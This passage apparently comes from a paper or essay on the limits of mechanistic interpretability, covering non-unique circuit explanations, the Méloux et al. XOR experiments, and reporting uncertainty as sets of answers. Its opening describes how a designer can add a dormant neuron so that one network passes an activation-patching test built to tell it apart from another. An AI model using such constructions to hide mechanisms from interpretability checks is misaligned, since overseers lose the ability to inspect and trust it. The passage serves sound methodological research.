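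A designer can defeat this test by adding one more neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle \varphi_2 - \varphi_1, y\rangle)$, to the Romance output of network A. This neuron is inactive on both natural activations but outputs 1 on $\varphi_2$, so network A then responds to the intervention exactly as B does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the absence of such dormant circuits among the assumptions behind activation patching, which replaces part of an activation with its value on another input. The extra neuron is visible in the weights, but in a large model someone would have to recognise it among millions of others.

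Even without a designer, causal tests often leave many explanations standing. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list candidate explanations exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested explanations in two ways:

- They searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its output with everything else removed, and then for logic gates consistent with each neuron in the circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 interpretations each.
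- They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's intermediate steps under every intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. No network had exactly one interpretation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match by the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates.

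The first method probably overstates the problem, because it counts circuits that differ by a single connection as separate. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which constrain an explanation much less than language does. The second method is harder to dismiss, since it counts only minimal matches that hold under every intervention. Méloux and colleagues concede that large models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale has to show why.

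*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families, using natural-language questions. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is some evidence that the ambiguity also occurs outside toy networks, though it may be milder where a model's behaviour is clear-cut.

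More specific interventions can remove some of this ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network with two parallel pathways, each sufficient for the behaviour. Either pathway alone passes a test of whether a circuit reproduces the behaviour. The paper shows that adding interventions on single components makes the explanation unique in this case. Such results require the tester to know what kind of ambiguity to look for, and a designer can choose one the tester hasn't thought of.

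### Reporting the uncertainty

A method can also return a set of answers. For the activations of A and B, it could truthfully report that the direction for French lies between $d_2$ and $\varphi_2$, if those are the limits of the class. This set would contain the true direction in both networks, and the user could infer from its 45° width that more data of the same kind won't determine which direction is correct.

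Standard errors based on the oracle property can understate the uncertainty in a sparse estimate. Leeb and Pötscher warn that the estimate's distribution can have two peaks at any sample size, even though its limit at each fixed parameter is normal. For example, with 10,000 observations and a true mean of 0.1, Hodges' estimator returns exactly 0 half the time and averages about 0.108 otherwise. A user who trusts the limiting theory would attach no uncertainty to the zero, so her nominal 95% intervals would contain the true mean less than half the time.

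Comparing training runs can understate how much dictionaries can vary, because every run may converge to the same absorbed dictionary. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that low loss doesn't show that a method has recovered the true factor, because the evidence must also rule out other explanations that fit equally well.

A set of answers is reliable only if the assumed class of networks includes the actual one. If the user assumes a coherence of at most 0.1, she reports a narrow range around $\varphi_2$, which excludes the truth if the network is B. She can state that assumption so that others can question it, and test it with interventions where possible. If a designer chose the network adversarially, she would have to widen the range to cover every network that could have produced the activations. That range may be too wide to support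 any conclusion about whether a feature is absent.
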